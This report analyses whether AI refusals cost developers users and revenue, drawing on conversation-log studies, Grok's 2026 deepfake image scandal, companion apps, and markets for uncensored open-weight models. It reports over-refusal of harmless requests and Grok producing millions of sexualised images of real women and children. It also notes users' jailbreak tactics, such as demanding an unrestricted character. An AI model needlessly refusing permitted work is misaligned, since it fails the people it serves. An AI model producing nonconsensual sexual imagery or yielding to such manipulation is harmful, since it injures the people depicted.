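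The average over all the conversations estimates the effect of a refusal only for conversations in which the model refused, so it does not show what would happen if the model refused ordinary, risk-free requests.

Kireyev applied the method to 15 models. Some models appeared in more than one set of conversations, so there were 19 estimates, of which 13 were precise enough for the main analysis. Seven of the 13 showed a statistically significant fall in continuation, ranging from 2.9 to 17.4 percentage points. The other six were compatible with no effect.

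The conversations came from two research projects. LMSYS-Chat-1M collected them from a public demonstration site in 2023, and WildChat collected them from a free chatbot that ran OpenAI's models. Kireyev took one general sample from WildChat and another chosen to include more risky prompts.

| Model | Conversations | Effect of a refusal on continuation (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
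| GPT-4, March 2023 | WildChat, risky | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | WildChat, risky | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
| Vicuna-33b | LMSYS | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024 | WildChat, risky | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, general | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
| Vicuna-13b | LMSYS | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, risky | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |
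| GPT-4o mini | WildChat, risky | −4.9 | −11.5 to +1.8 |
| Koala-13b | LMSYS | −3.1 | −6.4 to +0.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | WildChat, general | −1.0 | −2.4 to +0.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | WildChat, risky | −0.2 | −0.7 to +0.3 |
| Llama-13b | LMSYS | +0.3 | −1.2 to +1.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | WildChat, risky | +8.2 | −5.9 to +22.2 |

Some of these effects are large. In the sample for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, 36% to 41% of people continued after an answer, so a 13-point fall would mean about a third fewer people continuing.

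The estimates could still be wrong if something not captured by the 1,024 numbers or the risk score, such as a phrase meant to trick the model, affects both refusals and users' behaviour. For six of the 13 estimates, a hidden factor would have to more than triple the odds of a refusal between matched conversations to overturn the result. Errors by the AI judge could also distort the results. When Kireyev relabelled the responses with a different classifier, six of the seven significant results remained significant, although this check did not account for people who appeared in the data more than once.

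### Why the cost of a refusal varies

Across the three GPT-4 versions, the effect shrank from 17.4 to 13.4 and then 9.8 points. The pattern is suggestive, but the confidence intervals overlap. The versions also served different people at different times, so better-worded refusals, more patient users or chance could all explain the decline. Fewer refusals would explain it less well, because the refusal rate on the riskiest prompts rose from 11% to 42% between the first two versions before falling to 26% in the third.

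The wording of a refusal may affect users' behaviour as well as their ratings. For the November 2023 version, shorter refusals reduced continuation by 16.6 points and longer ones by 9.6. The model may have given longer refusals to different requests, so length alone may not explain the difference. But the difference is consistent with what Wester and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues found when they asked people directly.

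GPT-4o lost 7.6 points for a refusal in the general sample and 2.9 in the riskier one, even though both samples involved the same version of the model, on the same website, in roughly the same months. Kireyev concludes that the loss depends partly on who is using a model and what they ask for. That seems plausible, although these two intervals also overlap. If Kireyev is right, no single figure applies to every developer, and a company whose customers are mostly office workers could lose more or less from a refusal than one whose customers are mostly role-players.

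GPT-4.1 mini, released in April 2025 and the newest model in the analysis, showed almost no effect despite refusing about 14% of the risky prompts. This might mean refusals have become less off-putting. But the estimate is based on about 1,000 users, and a minority of them produced 96% of the conversations, so another group might have behaved differently.

### Staying to argue

Across the 13 sets of conversations, 58% of the messages people wrote after a refusal repeated or rephrased the request. In another 20%, people tried to get round the refusal by threatening or manipulating the model, or by asking it to play an unrestricted character. They used such tactics in only 6.5% of messages after the model had answered.

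People seemed more likely to continue after a refusal from GPT-3.5 Turbo, probably because of empty messages, which made up 41% of the follow-ups in that sample. An empty message made the model respond again, often with what it had just refused to write. When Kireyev compared only conversations from different users, the apparent increase fell from about 7 points to 1.9 and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

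Some of the people who stayed after a refusal were arguing with the chatbot, so Kireyev regards the estimated losses as a minimum for how much satisfied use is lost. But the estimates could overstate how many customers a developer loses, because someone who abandons a conversation after a refusal may paste the same request into a new one. In one of Kireyev's examples, two identical prompts came from the same internet address in the same month. The user dropped the conversation in which the model refused and continued the one in which it answered.

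In the three largest WildChat samples, both conversations in 77% to 84% of the closely matched pairs came from the same internet address. Comparing different users did not reduce the losses for GPT-4, so repeat users did not create the effect. But many people who seemed to leave must have used the website again at some point, since they appear in its records more than once.

### From a dropped conversation to a lost customer

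If refusals are rare, they can have a small effect overall even when each one has a large effect. Suppose a chatbot refuses in 2% of conversations and each refusal lowers the chance that the user continues by 7.6 percentage points, the figure for GPT-4o in the general sample. Overall continuation would fall by 0.02 × 7.6, or about 0.15 percentage points, for example from 40% to 39.85%.

The real refusal rate in that sample was somewhat higher, at 3.6%. GPT-4o refused at the start of 540 of the 14,848 conversations, counting only prompts with some risk. That rate implies a fall of about 0.28 points. If each refusal had the same effect, a role-play app whose model refused a fifth of requests would see a fall of 1.5 points. Permissiveness could therefore matter much more to a niche product than to a general assistant.

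These averages could hide a larger effect on individual customers. If refusals occurred in 2% of conversations at random, someone who had 100 conversations a month would have an 87% chance of getting at least one. In practice, refusals fall mostly on people who ask about sensitive subjects. These people may be few but very likely to leave, and they would barely affect an average over all conversations.

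Kireyev cites a 2020 study of a banking chatbot in which about 45% of long-term departures followed a single failure to make progress, and 90% followed three or fewer. This suggests that people can give up on a chatbot quickly. But some of those who left may have been about to leave anyway, and many customers who stayed may have met similar failures. A banking chatbot that fails to understand a request is also quite different from a general-purpose one that declines to help.

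The effect on revenue is even less certain. A developer that charges a flat monthly fee earns nothing extra when a subscriber sends another message, and it has to pay for the computing. Refusals reduce its revenue only if they eventually lead people to cancel, choose a cheaper plan or warn others away. An ad-funded chatbot would lose revenue sooner, because shorter conversations leave less room for adverts.

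Kireyev studied conversations from two free websites that attracted enthusiasts and people testing the models, and warns against applying the figures to consumer products. The websites' users had no subscription to cancel, and people with years of saved conversations might put up with more refusals before leaving.

The same model may also refuse paying customers more or less often than it refused WildChat's users. Lipphardt and colleagues (2026) found that moderation was consistently stricter on major chatbots' own websites than through the programming interfaces that other companies use to access the same models. WildChat ran OpenAI's models outside ChatGPT, so ChatGPT's users may have seen more refusals than WildChat's did.

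The models are also old by the standards of late 2026, and companies have since been working to reduce over-refusal. Refusals still annoy customers, as the complaints about Anthropic's Fable 5 showed. Professionals who pay for a tool and need it to finish a job may react more strongly than visitors to a free website, but they may also be more reluctant to give up a better model. The older conversations cannot show which of these effects is stronger.

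Developers could find out whether refusals lead subscribers to cancel by testing looser rules on a random half of them and counting cancellations over several months. Kireyev points out that testing this with risky requests would mean answering some that the company's own policy says to refuse. That objection is much weaker for harmless requests that a model refuses by mistake. Businesses that build on another developer's model cannot run either kind of test, because they cannot adjust its refusals.

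## Grok's growth during and after the 2026 image scandal

At the start of 2026, xAI's Grok carried out millions of requests for nonconsensual sexual images of real people, which OpenAI's rules forbid, and daily downloads of its app roughly doubled. Any growth these requests caused came from permitting a harmful use.

### From the first images to the restrictions

Grok has its own app and website, as well as an account on X (formerly Twitter), the social network owned by xAI. X users could send the account a photograph and ask for changes, and Grok would post the result publicly. In late December 2025, users began asking it to alter photographs of real women and children so that they appeared undressed or in sexual poses. The targets included actors, musicians, influencers and ordinary X users. Nolan (2026), in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation*,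 reported that some victims felt violated and that many said X had ignored their complaints and left the images up.

Interest surged on 31 December, when Elon Musk posted a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images between then and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days. It conservatively estimates that 1.8 million of these were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which researches online abuse, also counted sexualised images of men and children and put the total at just over three million, including more than 23,000 of children.

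Grok produced sexualised images on a scale that specialist websites had never reached. In a 24-hour analysis that Nolan cites, the researcher Genevieve Oh found that Grok's account produced about 6,700 such images an hour, while the five other leading sites averaged 79.

On 8 January, X limited Grok's image creation to paying users, and Grok's account announced the change the next day. The number of images fell sharply, but subscribers could still make them. The British prime minister's spokesperson said X had merely turned an unlawful feature into "a premium service".

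On 14 January, X went further and said Grok's account would no longer edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. Kapoor (2026) reports in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* that X also began blocking users from generating such images on its network in places where they are illegal. Indonesia and Malaysia had already blocked Grok, and several other governments were investigating it. The limit to paying users stayed in place.

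These rules applied to Grok on X, but Conger and colleagues found that the separate app and website still let people make sexual images in private. In February, Reuters found that the chatbot would still produce near-nude images of real people, according to The Financial Express' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share* (2026). Grok also kept a "Spicy" image mode. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI that month and later warned investors that the mode could create regulatory and reputational problems, as Gizmodo reported.

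### Downloads and users

Apptopia, AppMagic and Similarweb estimate how many people download and use apps. *Grok Is Gaining on ChatGPT and Gemini* (Kantrowitz, 2026) and The Financial Express both give Apptopia's figures. Social Media Today repeats AppMagic estimates reported in the *Wall Street Journal*, and JFeed repeats Similarweb estimates reported in *Forbes*.

| Measure | Firm | December 2025 | January 2026 | April 2026 |
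|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads per day | Apptopia | about 500,000 (late in the month) | nearly 1 million (early in the month) | no figure |
| Downloads per month | AppMagic | no figure | over 20 million | 8.3 million |
| Share of daily US chatbot app users | Apptopia, in Kantrowitz | 12.0% | 15.2% | no figure |
| US market share | Apptopia, in The Financial Express | 14% | 17.8% | no figure |
| Daily users of the mobile app | Similarweb | no figure | no figure | 12.2 million |

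The two sets of Apptopia shares probably come from the same data, although they look contradictory. In The Financial Express, the January shares for the three biggest apps, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, add up to 100%, apart from rounding, so they must exclude Claude and every other chatbot. Kantrowitz compares Grok with a larger group that includes Claude, Copilot, Perplexity and DeepSeek. Kantrowitz's figure for Grok is about 85% of The Financial Express's in both December and January, which is what we would expect if the three biggest apps had about 85% of the larger group's users. Grok's share grew by about 27% in a month on either measure.

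None of these series covers the months before, during and after the scandal, but two can be roughly combined. AppMagic's January total averages about 650,000 downloads a day, which is between Apptopia's figures for late December and early January, so the two firms seem to be counting on a similar scale. AppMagic's April total averages about 277,000 a day. If the two firms' figures are comparable, Grok was getting just over half as many new downloads in April as just before the scandal.

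If a burst of curiosity had ended, downloads would have returned to about 500,000 a day, but they fell further. Some people who would have tried Grok in the spring may have done so in January instead, or December downloads may have been unusually high. Grok may also have become less attractive because xAI charged for more of it or because rival chatbots improved.

Downloads measure new users, so they can fall while existing users stay. Similarweb estimated that the Grok app's daily users fell from 13.9 million in March to 12.2 million in April, and that daily visits to the website fell from 10.5 million to 9.3 million. Both declines were much smaller than the drop in downloads, though they cover only one month. xAI has not published how many of the people who installed Grok in early January were still using it in April.

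The images did not obviously drive users away from X. Social Media Today, citing SpaceX's IPO filing, reports that X's monthly users rose from about 520 million in December to 550 million in March. The total could still hide departures among women, who were most of the targets.

### Was permissiveness the cause?

Republic World's *Musk's Grok Chatbot Falls Behind as ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini Surge Ahead* gives the simplest explanation for these figures, which is that people came for the images and lost interest once xAI restricted them. The timing fits, since downloads jumped as the images spread and Grok's US share rose in the same month.

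But Grok had been growing quickly for a year. By Apptopia's broader measure, its share rose from 1.6% in January 2025 to 12.0% in December, an average of about 0.9 percentage points a month, or about 20% a month if growth compounds. Without any scandal, Grok would have reached 12.9% in January 2026 if it had kept adding points at that average rate, or 14.4% if it had kept compounding. It reached 15.2%, so the scandal and everything else new that month added perhaps 0.8 to 2.3 points. The range is rough because Grok's growth in 2025 may have come in bursts. Appfigures' *Grok's Mobile Revenue More Than Doubled This Summer* (2025) describes one of them.

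Another kind of permissiveness may have contributed to Grok's earlier growth. Before the scandal, Grok offered an anime companion that would engage in sexual fantasies with some prodding. Kantrowitz suggests that xAI built such features to attract men, who made up 82% of Grok's weekly users. That percentage is weak evidence that the features worked, because men also made up 78% of the users of Claude, which has no such companion.

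Nate Elliott, an analyst at the research firm Emarketer, suspects that promotion on X was the biggest reason for Grok's growth. X put Grok in its navigation bar and included premium access in some of its subscriptions. That promotion helps explain how Grok grew so large but not why it jumped in January, because X had been promoting it in December too.

X may have helped Grok grow in January mainly by making the images public. Each image appeared under Grok's name to people who had not asked for it, which advertised what Grok could do. On 6 January, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced that a four-day surge had brought the highest engagement in the network's history, although he did not mention the images. A developer without a social network could permit the same requests and get much less attention.

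People could use Grok's account on X without downloading anything, so it is unclear why the scandal led them to install the app. Some may have wanted to make sexual images in private. Others may have read about Grok in the news and wanted to see what it was. News coverage can increase downloads whether a developer is permissive or strict, as Claude's rise up Apple's chart after the Pentagon dispute suggests.

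January was also a good month for other apps. *Another Billion Dollar Month* (Ariel, 2026) estimates that downloads of the top ten apps rose 6% from December and that ChatGPT had its best month ever, with 56 million downloads. Grok entered the top ten on Apple's App Store for the first time, with 7 million. A 6% rise is far too small to explain Grok's doubling, so something specific to Grok must have caused most of it. The most likely causes are the flood of images and the publicity around it, but the figures can't separate their effects.

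### Why did downloads fall?

It is even harder to tell whether the restrictions caused the decline that followed, because the change on 8 January was both a safety measure and a paywall. Free users who left might have wanted sexual images of real people, or they might have wanted harmless images but objected to paying for them. Social Media Today suggests that limiting some functions to paying users reduced interest in Grok, and notes that the limit also suited xAI's efforts to make more money.

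The two January changes could have shown whether people would pay to be allowed to make the images. From 8 to 14 January, subscribers could still make them on X, while free users could not. If people would pay for this, new subscriptions should have jumped in those six days and fallen after 14 January, when subscribers lost the permission too. Neither xAI nor SpaceX has released the daily subscription figures needed to check this.

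Grok's app also remained permissive after the rules on X changed. If access to sexual images had been the main attraction, some people should have moved from X to the app, which would have helped downloads. Instead, downloads fell. This is evidence against the idea that permissiveness alone could sustain Grok's growth, but it isn't conclusive, because many people may have assumed that the restrictions covered the app or may not have wanted to pay.

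People kept using Grok to make images. In February, an xAI executive told employees that Grok had generated 6 billion images in the previous 30 days, six times as many as Google had reported for its own image generator over a similar period. If that number is right, Grok was generating 200 million images a day, about 400 times the rate at which its account had posted them during the scandal, so most of its image business did not depend on those public posts. The executive did not say how many of the 6 billion images were sexual or how many showed real people.

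xAI had other problems that spring. Several co-founders and senior engineers left, and in March Musk said that the company "was not built right first time around" and would have to be rebuilt. Rivals were meanwhile releasing better models. Any of these could have cost Grok users even if xAI had never changed its rules on images.

### How many people paid

A survey by the research firm Recon Analytics suggests that the extra attention did not bring Grok more paying customers in the United States. In the second quarter of 2026, 0.174% of respondents paid for Grok, compared with 0.173% a year earlier. More than 6% paid for ChatGPT.

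Republic World and JFeed report that the survey covered 260,000 Americans. If all of them answered in that quarter, about 450 paid for Grok. With so few subscribers in the sample, the survey could have missed a 10% rise, but it would probably have detected a doubling. It may also have missed people who get Grok through an X subscription and do not think of themselves as paying for it.

According to SpaceX, 117 million people used Grok at least once in March 2026, including those who used it inside X, and about 1.9 million subscribed to a SuperGrok plan. Fortune (2026) calculates that these subscribers were 1.6% of users, compared with roughly 5% for ChatGPT in 2025. Another 4.4 million people paid for X Premium, which can include better access to Grok. Counting them would raise the share to 5.4%, but many presumably pay for other features of X.

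According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Grok and X subscriptions brought in $177 million more in the first quarter of 2026, which began with the scandal, than in the same quarter of 2025. Much of that increase probably reflects growth during 2025, when annual subscription revenue rose by $365 million.

Earlier growth could explain most of the $177 million increase. If subscription revenue was level throughout 2024 and then rose by the same amount every quarter, it would have had to rise by $36.5 million each quarter to produce the $365 million annual increase in 2025. At that pace, revenue in the first quarter of 2026 would have been $146 million higher than a year earlier, leaving only $31 million to attribute to the scandal, the paywall and anything else new. If growth had already sped up in late 2025, even less would be left.

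Either amount is small beside the $2.47 billion SpaceX's AI division lost in the quarter. Most of that loss came from spending on research and computing, which xAI would have needed regardless of what it allowed Grok to do. Still, Grok's growth, whatever caused it, was far from producing a profit.

Advertising revenue, however, fell by $100 million from a year earlier, more than a fifth of what X earned from adverts in an average quarter of 2025. SpaceX blames a rebuild of its advertising system that briefly disrupted sales. The images may have driven advertisers away, and the company has an interest in offering another explanation, though it could face legal trouble for misleading investors. The division's legal expenses also rose by $33 million, but SpaceX does not say how much of the increase was related to Grok's images.

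### The second half of 2026

Some figures published in the summer still made Grok look successful. *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads* (Constantin, 2026) cites Similarweb in listing Grok among the chatbots that were surging as ChatGPT lost share of web visits. But the figures cover the year to May 2026, so they include Grok's rapid growth in late 2025 and could easily hide a decline in the spring. Total visits to generative AI websites rose by 70% over the period, so a chatbot could have grown quickly without gaining on its rivals.

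Later figures are less favorable to Grok. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports that Grok and ChatGPT's four other rivals each had less than 10% of use across the six chatbots' websites and apps in September. In December, International Business Times' *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs Grok vs Claude* (2026) concluded that Grok had "stalled after a strong start", while ChatGPT added the most users and Claude grew fastest in percentage terms.

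Claude's share of worldwide visits to chatbot websites rose from under 2% to 11.7% in the year to October, despite the complaints about over-refusal in Fable 5. People may have chosen Claude for its abilities and put up with the refusals, so its growth isn't evidence that strictness attracts customers. But Grok's looser rules evidently weren't enough to keep it ahead of Claude, which it had passed in the US app market only months before.

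SpaceX's revenue figures could give the opposite impression. Its AI division took in $818 million in the first quarter and $2.56 billion in the second, according to Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026). Subscriptions to Grok and X contributed to the rise, but so did new contracts to supply other companies with computing power, according to the results summary in ICTbusiness' *€24 Billion Awarded to 614 Projects Supporting Critical Tech in Europe*.

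In the third quarter, the division's revenue reached $7.56 billion. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) attributes the growth to computing leases and the purchase of the coding tool Cursor as well as to Grok. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had agreed to pay $15 billion a year for access to xAI's data centres. If it was paying at the full rate by then, its payments made up about half of the division's revenue that quarter.

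## Companion apps, image generators and open-weight models

People who want something that ChatGPT or Claude refuses to produce can use a companion app (a chatbot for friendship, romance or role-play) or download an open-weight model and run it themselves. Three suppliers of such products, Replika, Character.AI and Stability AI, tightened their rules on known dates, and their users' reactions give some idea of how much those users valued looser rules.

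### Replika's ban on erotic role-play

Replika offers a customisable companion. Basic conversation is free, but a subscription, at $19.99 a month or about $70 a year, let users make the chatbot a romantic partner and engage in erotic role-play with it. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could get sexual content. Replika then removed erotic role-play for everyone, and companions that had engaged in it began changing the subject. *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (Tong, 2023) reported that Eugenia Kuyda, Replika's chief executive, denied that the Italian order or investor pressure had prompted the change.

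*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023 to study users' reactions. After the change, negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141. Posts containing "refund" rose from 3 to 321, or from 0.1% to 3.3% of the total, and posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 4 to 63. Negativity did not rise in the same way during the same period in 2022, or when Replika released an unrelated feature.

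These posts show how strongly some users felt, but not how many cancelled or got refunds. Only 3,784 people wrote them, about 0.2% of the two million users Replika claimed, and people who post about a chatbot are probably more attached to it than most users.

Many users seemed to be grieving rather than complaining about a missing feature. When De Freitas and colleagues read 100 posts that their software had classified as sad, 60 linked the sadness to changes in the user's companion. In a separate experiment with 320 users of various companion apps, the researchers asked about half to imagine that an update had made their companion cold. Those users averaged 51 on a 100-point scale of mourning, compared with 8 for users told that nothing had changed. The average fell to 39 if users could return to the old version.

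Replika tried a similar remedy. On 24 March 2023, seven weeks after the Italian order, it let customers who had joined before 1 February, but not newer ones, switch back to the earlier version, Tong reported. Replika could have compared how long the two groups kept their subscriptions, but it has not published such figures.

The available figures do not suggest that the ban ruined Replika's business. The company told Tong in March that it had 250,000 paying subscribers, and by July it claimed 500,000 (Kahn, 2023, *Stigma of dating a chatbot will fade, Replika CEO predicts*). If both numbers are right, subscriptions doubled in four months even though new customers could not get erotic role-play in the main app. But these are the company's own round figures, and interest in chatbots was growing quickly that year. Replika had also restored the feature for the customers most likely to miss it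 and launched a separate app, Blush, for romantic and sexual relationships.

People familiar with the company disagree about how much sex contributed to its growth. Artem Rodichev, its former head of AI, told Tong that Replika emphasised sexual content once it realised this could increase subscriptions. Kuyda disputed that the company had lured users with promises of sex. She told Kahn's audience that the change was necessary to make the chatbots safe and commercially acceptable to most users. Kahn described the people it angered as a small but devoted group.

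Sexual content also put some people off. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025) describes Replika reviews that complain of uninvited sexual remarks, including some from users who said the chatbot continued after they told it they were minors.

### Character.AI's limits on minors

Character.AI lets people chat with fictional characters. According to Tong, it removed pornographic content in early 2023 and soon afterwards raised more than $200 million from the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The company said it had never supported pornography. Tong also quotes an investor who said many leading venture-capital firms avoid "vice" industries, so a stricter policy may have helped Character.AI raise money.

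In October 2025, after several lawsuits accused it of endangering children, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then, it would limit them to two hours a day, Fortune (2025) reported. About 10% of its roughly 20 million monthly users were under 18, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. Dataconomy (2025) reports that the number of under-18 users had already fallen noticeably after earlier safeguards, including limits on romantic dialogue. Some teenagers may have left because of those limits, but others may have started giving a false age.

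Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" (*An Update on Character.ai*, 2026). The ban on minors does not seem to have been the main cause. *Character.AI破产启示录* (杨, 2026) still puts monthly users above 20 million, though that figure may be out of date. *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) reports that monthly advertising revenue rose from $0.5 million to $2.5 million over 13 months, a period that probably includes the ban.

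The larger problem was that people used the product heavily without paying for it. Only about 139,000 users, or 0.7%, subscribed, whereas Replika said a quarter of its users paid. PYMNTS notes in *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) that a companion app's computing costs rise with every conversation. Character.AI spent $56.1 million on computing in the first eight months of 2026, or about $7 million a month, nearly three times its best monthly advertising revenue. Koebler reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026) that the company was still losing a lot of money even after making the product worse for users.

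Legal risk also made the company harder to sell, as did its founders' departure for Google in 2024. None of 28 potential buyers wanted the whole business, which investors had once valued at $2.5 billion. Disney offered $20 million to license some of the company's intellectual property.

Character.AI is an imperfect test of permissiveness, because it was stricter than many of its users wanted. A more permissive competitor might have persuaded more people to pay. But it would have had the same computing costs and probably greater legal risk, so even a large and devoted role-play audience would not have guaranteed a profit.

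### Stable Diffusion 2.0

Stability AI released the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022. People could download the model, so the company could not withdraw a version once it was public. In November it released version 2.0, after filtering adult images out of the training data. Fortune (2022) reports that the founder, Emad Mostaque, told users the company had to choose between preventing images of children and preventing pornographic ones, presumably because a model that could make both could combine them.

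The filter removed too much. Microsoft lists the filter's cut-off as a score of 0.1 for the likelihood that an image was unsafe, and describes this as conservative. According to Weights & Biases, the filter left fewer people in the training images, so version 2.0 was worse at drawing people, including clothed people. This is similar to over-refusal, since customers who had no interest in nudity also got a worse product.

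Users also found that version 2.0 was worse at depicting celebrities and imitating particular artists. Some accused Stability AI of removing the artists' work. According to The Decoder, Mostaque said the company had replaced the component that connects words with images, and the new one responded differently to artists' names. Because users were protesting several changes at once, it is hard to tell how many would have objected to the loss of nudity alone.

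For version 2.1, Stability AI kept its restriction on adult material but relaxed the filter so that it discarded fewer harmless images. This fixed some of the problems the filter had caused with other images, and the model drew people better.

Many people kept using the older model. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) found in *Deepfakes on Demand* that Stable Diffusion 1.5 still had more than 3 million downloads a month on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, about two years after version 2.0 came out. Version 1.5 and Stable Diffusion XL, a later model, were the two most popular versions, ahead of both 2.0 and 2.1.

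Permissiveness is only one possible reason people kept using Stable Diffusion 1.5. Version 1.5 was better than 2.0 at drawing people and could imitate more artists. Users had also made many add-ons for Stable Diffusion, and an add-on for one version often doesn't work with another. This is an indirect network effect, like the supply of tapes for a video recorder. Downloads are also a poor measure of how many people use a model, because one person or automated system can download it many times.

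Better technology could still draw users away. Black Forest Labs released the image generator Flux in August 2024, and within about half a year it was getting more than a million downloads a month.

If some people did choose version 1.5 for its looser training data, Stability AI gained little, because they could download the model free and run it on their own computers. The company's stricter version competed mainly with its own earlier work. Creative Bloq also quotes a user who told others not to worry about the missing nudity because someone would soon add it back.

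### How much use is role-play?

The best data on open-weight models come from OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers and other users access to hundreds of models from different developers. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through it. Tokens are the pieces of text, often shorter than a word, that models read and write. The researchers work for OpenRouter and Andreessen Horowitz, which backed Character.AI, and both firms benefit if people think demand for AI is large and varied.

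By late 2025, open-weight models handled about a third of OpenRouter's tokens. Role-play accounted for about 52% of those, or about 17% of all tokens on the platform. Closed models such as Claude and Gemini, which people can use only through a developer's service, handled 42% of role-play, so role-play across all models was about 30% of tokens. The label "Adult" applied to 15.4% of role-play, or about 5% of all tokens, while programming made up more than half.

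These percentages are rough because they combine averages from slightly different periods. The adult share is probably too low. OpenRouter labelled only about 0.25% of prompts, using software that read no more than the first 1,000 characters of each. A story that becomes explicit after that point could easily count as an ordinary role-playing game.

Role-players seem to have moved toward open-weight models. Closed models' share of role-play tokens fell from about 70% in May 2025 to 42% late that year. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest one reason is that open-weight models often have fewer content filters. Open-weight models are also cheaper, which matters for long conversations, and several good ones came out that year. Even so, closed models kept a large share of role-play, so many role-players either did not need looser rules or thought a better model was worth the restrictions.

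Token counts also exaggerate how much money role-play brings in. OpenRouter's users paid about $0.39 per million tokens for a popular version of DeepSeek, an open-weight model, compared with $1.94 for Claude Sonnet 4. Role-play and casual chat often made up more than two-thirds of DeepSeek's use, while programming and other technical work made up over 80% of Claude's. If role-play were 30% of tokens, and all of it cost the lower price while everything else cost the higher one, it would account for only 8% of spending. This is a simplified example, and real prices vary much more.

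DeepSeek's users were also less loyal. About 40% of the people who started using Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025 were still active five months later. DeepSeek had no similarly stable group, although some people who left came back after trying other models. There is little other evidence on whether such customers stay, and this isn't encouraging for a developer that hopes to keep them through loose rules. But DeepSeek also attracted people with low prices, and they may have left for something cheaper.

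OpenRouter's data don't cover people's use of ChatGPT directly or of models they run at home. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) points out that when people run a model on their own computers, its developer cannot see what they ask it.

### Counting altered models

Researchers have tried to measure this hidden market by counting "uncensored" models, open-weight models altered to refuse less. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) found 3,471 original uncensored models on Hugging Face and 8,164 repackaged copies from January 2024 to early March 2026. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) examined 8,608 altered models, and *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) counted 11,598.

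The totals differ partly because the researchers counted different things. Lin and colleagues included models that had never had safeguards. Their most popular example, with over 19 million downloads, is Mistral-7B, an ordinary model that many people use as a starting point for their own. Its downloads are therefore weak evidence of demand for harmful or sexual content.

The number of models also measures supply rather than demand, since volunteers can publish thousands of models that hardly anyone uses. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub, a website for sharing software, that used or recommended uncensored models. Together they had about 11,600 stars (GitHub's equivalent of likes), or about seven each. General chatbots were the largest group, at 37%, while sexual role-play and storytelling made up about 6%. An AI classifier judged a quarter of the applications to be explicitly malicious,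 but nobody checked its accuracy.

A few such applications do earn money. Lin and colleagues report that Muah.AI had over 14,000 active users, many of whom paid $19.99 a month. If 14,000 users had paid, its revenue would have been about $3.4 million a year, which could support a small company.

Demand for deepfakes, realistic fake images of real people, is easier to measure. On Civitai, a website for sharing image models, Hawkins and colleagues found 34,439 models labelled "Celebrity", which people had downloaded almost 15 million times between November 2022 and December 2024. Most were add-ons that make an image generator depict a particular person. Some targeted people with small followings, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Of about 2,000 deepfake models studied more closely, 96% depicted women. Many models had tags or descriptions that suggested sexual use, although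 not all downloads would have led to sexual images.

Civitai's users tipped the creators of these models only about $1,500 in total, or one cent for every 100 downloads. Some creators may have earned money elsewhere, but people evidently expected to get these models free.

Civitai later banned models of real people. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) reports that about 5,000 of them then moved to Hugging Face, roughly one in seven of the models that Hawkins and colleagues had counted. The ban did not eliminate the supply, but most of the models do not seem to have reappeared on Hugging Face. Some of the rest may have moved to private groups or less visible websites.

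### A niche or a lead?

Companion apps make little money compared with general-purpose chatbots. Character.AI had about 139,000 subscribers worldwide in 2026. In the Recon Analytics survey for the second quarter of that year, over 6% of American respondents paid for ChatGPT. If the same share of all American adults paid, ChatGPT had around 16 million subscribers in the United States alone. Even Grok, which fewer people pay for, had 1.9 million SuperGrok subscribers.

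The difference in revenue is larger still. Character.AI's annual revenue was about $30 million, and Replika's 500,000 subscribers would have brought in about $35 million at the yearly price. Anthropic, which earns most of its money from other kinds of work, agreed to pay 500 times Character.AI's revenue each year for access to xAI's data centres. The general market is also growing quickly. Sensor Tower (2026) projected that time spent in generative AI apps would more than double in 2026.

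These figures omit many small apps and locally run models, and neither Character.AI nor Replika allowed everything. Even if unrestricted AI were several times larger than in these figures, it would still be a small part of the market. A few companies can support themselves in this niche, but there is little sign that offering unrestricted AI could give a developer the lead in general chatbots.

Even within this niche, it is hard to gain an advantage from permissiveness because competitors can easily match it. Venice.ai, which sells access to many models, paid for a version of an open-weight model that rarely refuses requests. According to 10a Labs, other people then published 73 repackaged copies of it on Hugging Face. Venice charges only $0.20 per million input tokens for one of its uncensored models. When several companies can offer the same permissive model, customers can choose between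 them on price or reliability.

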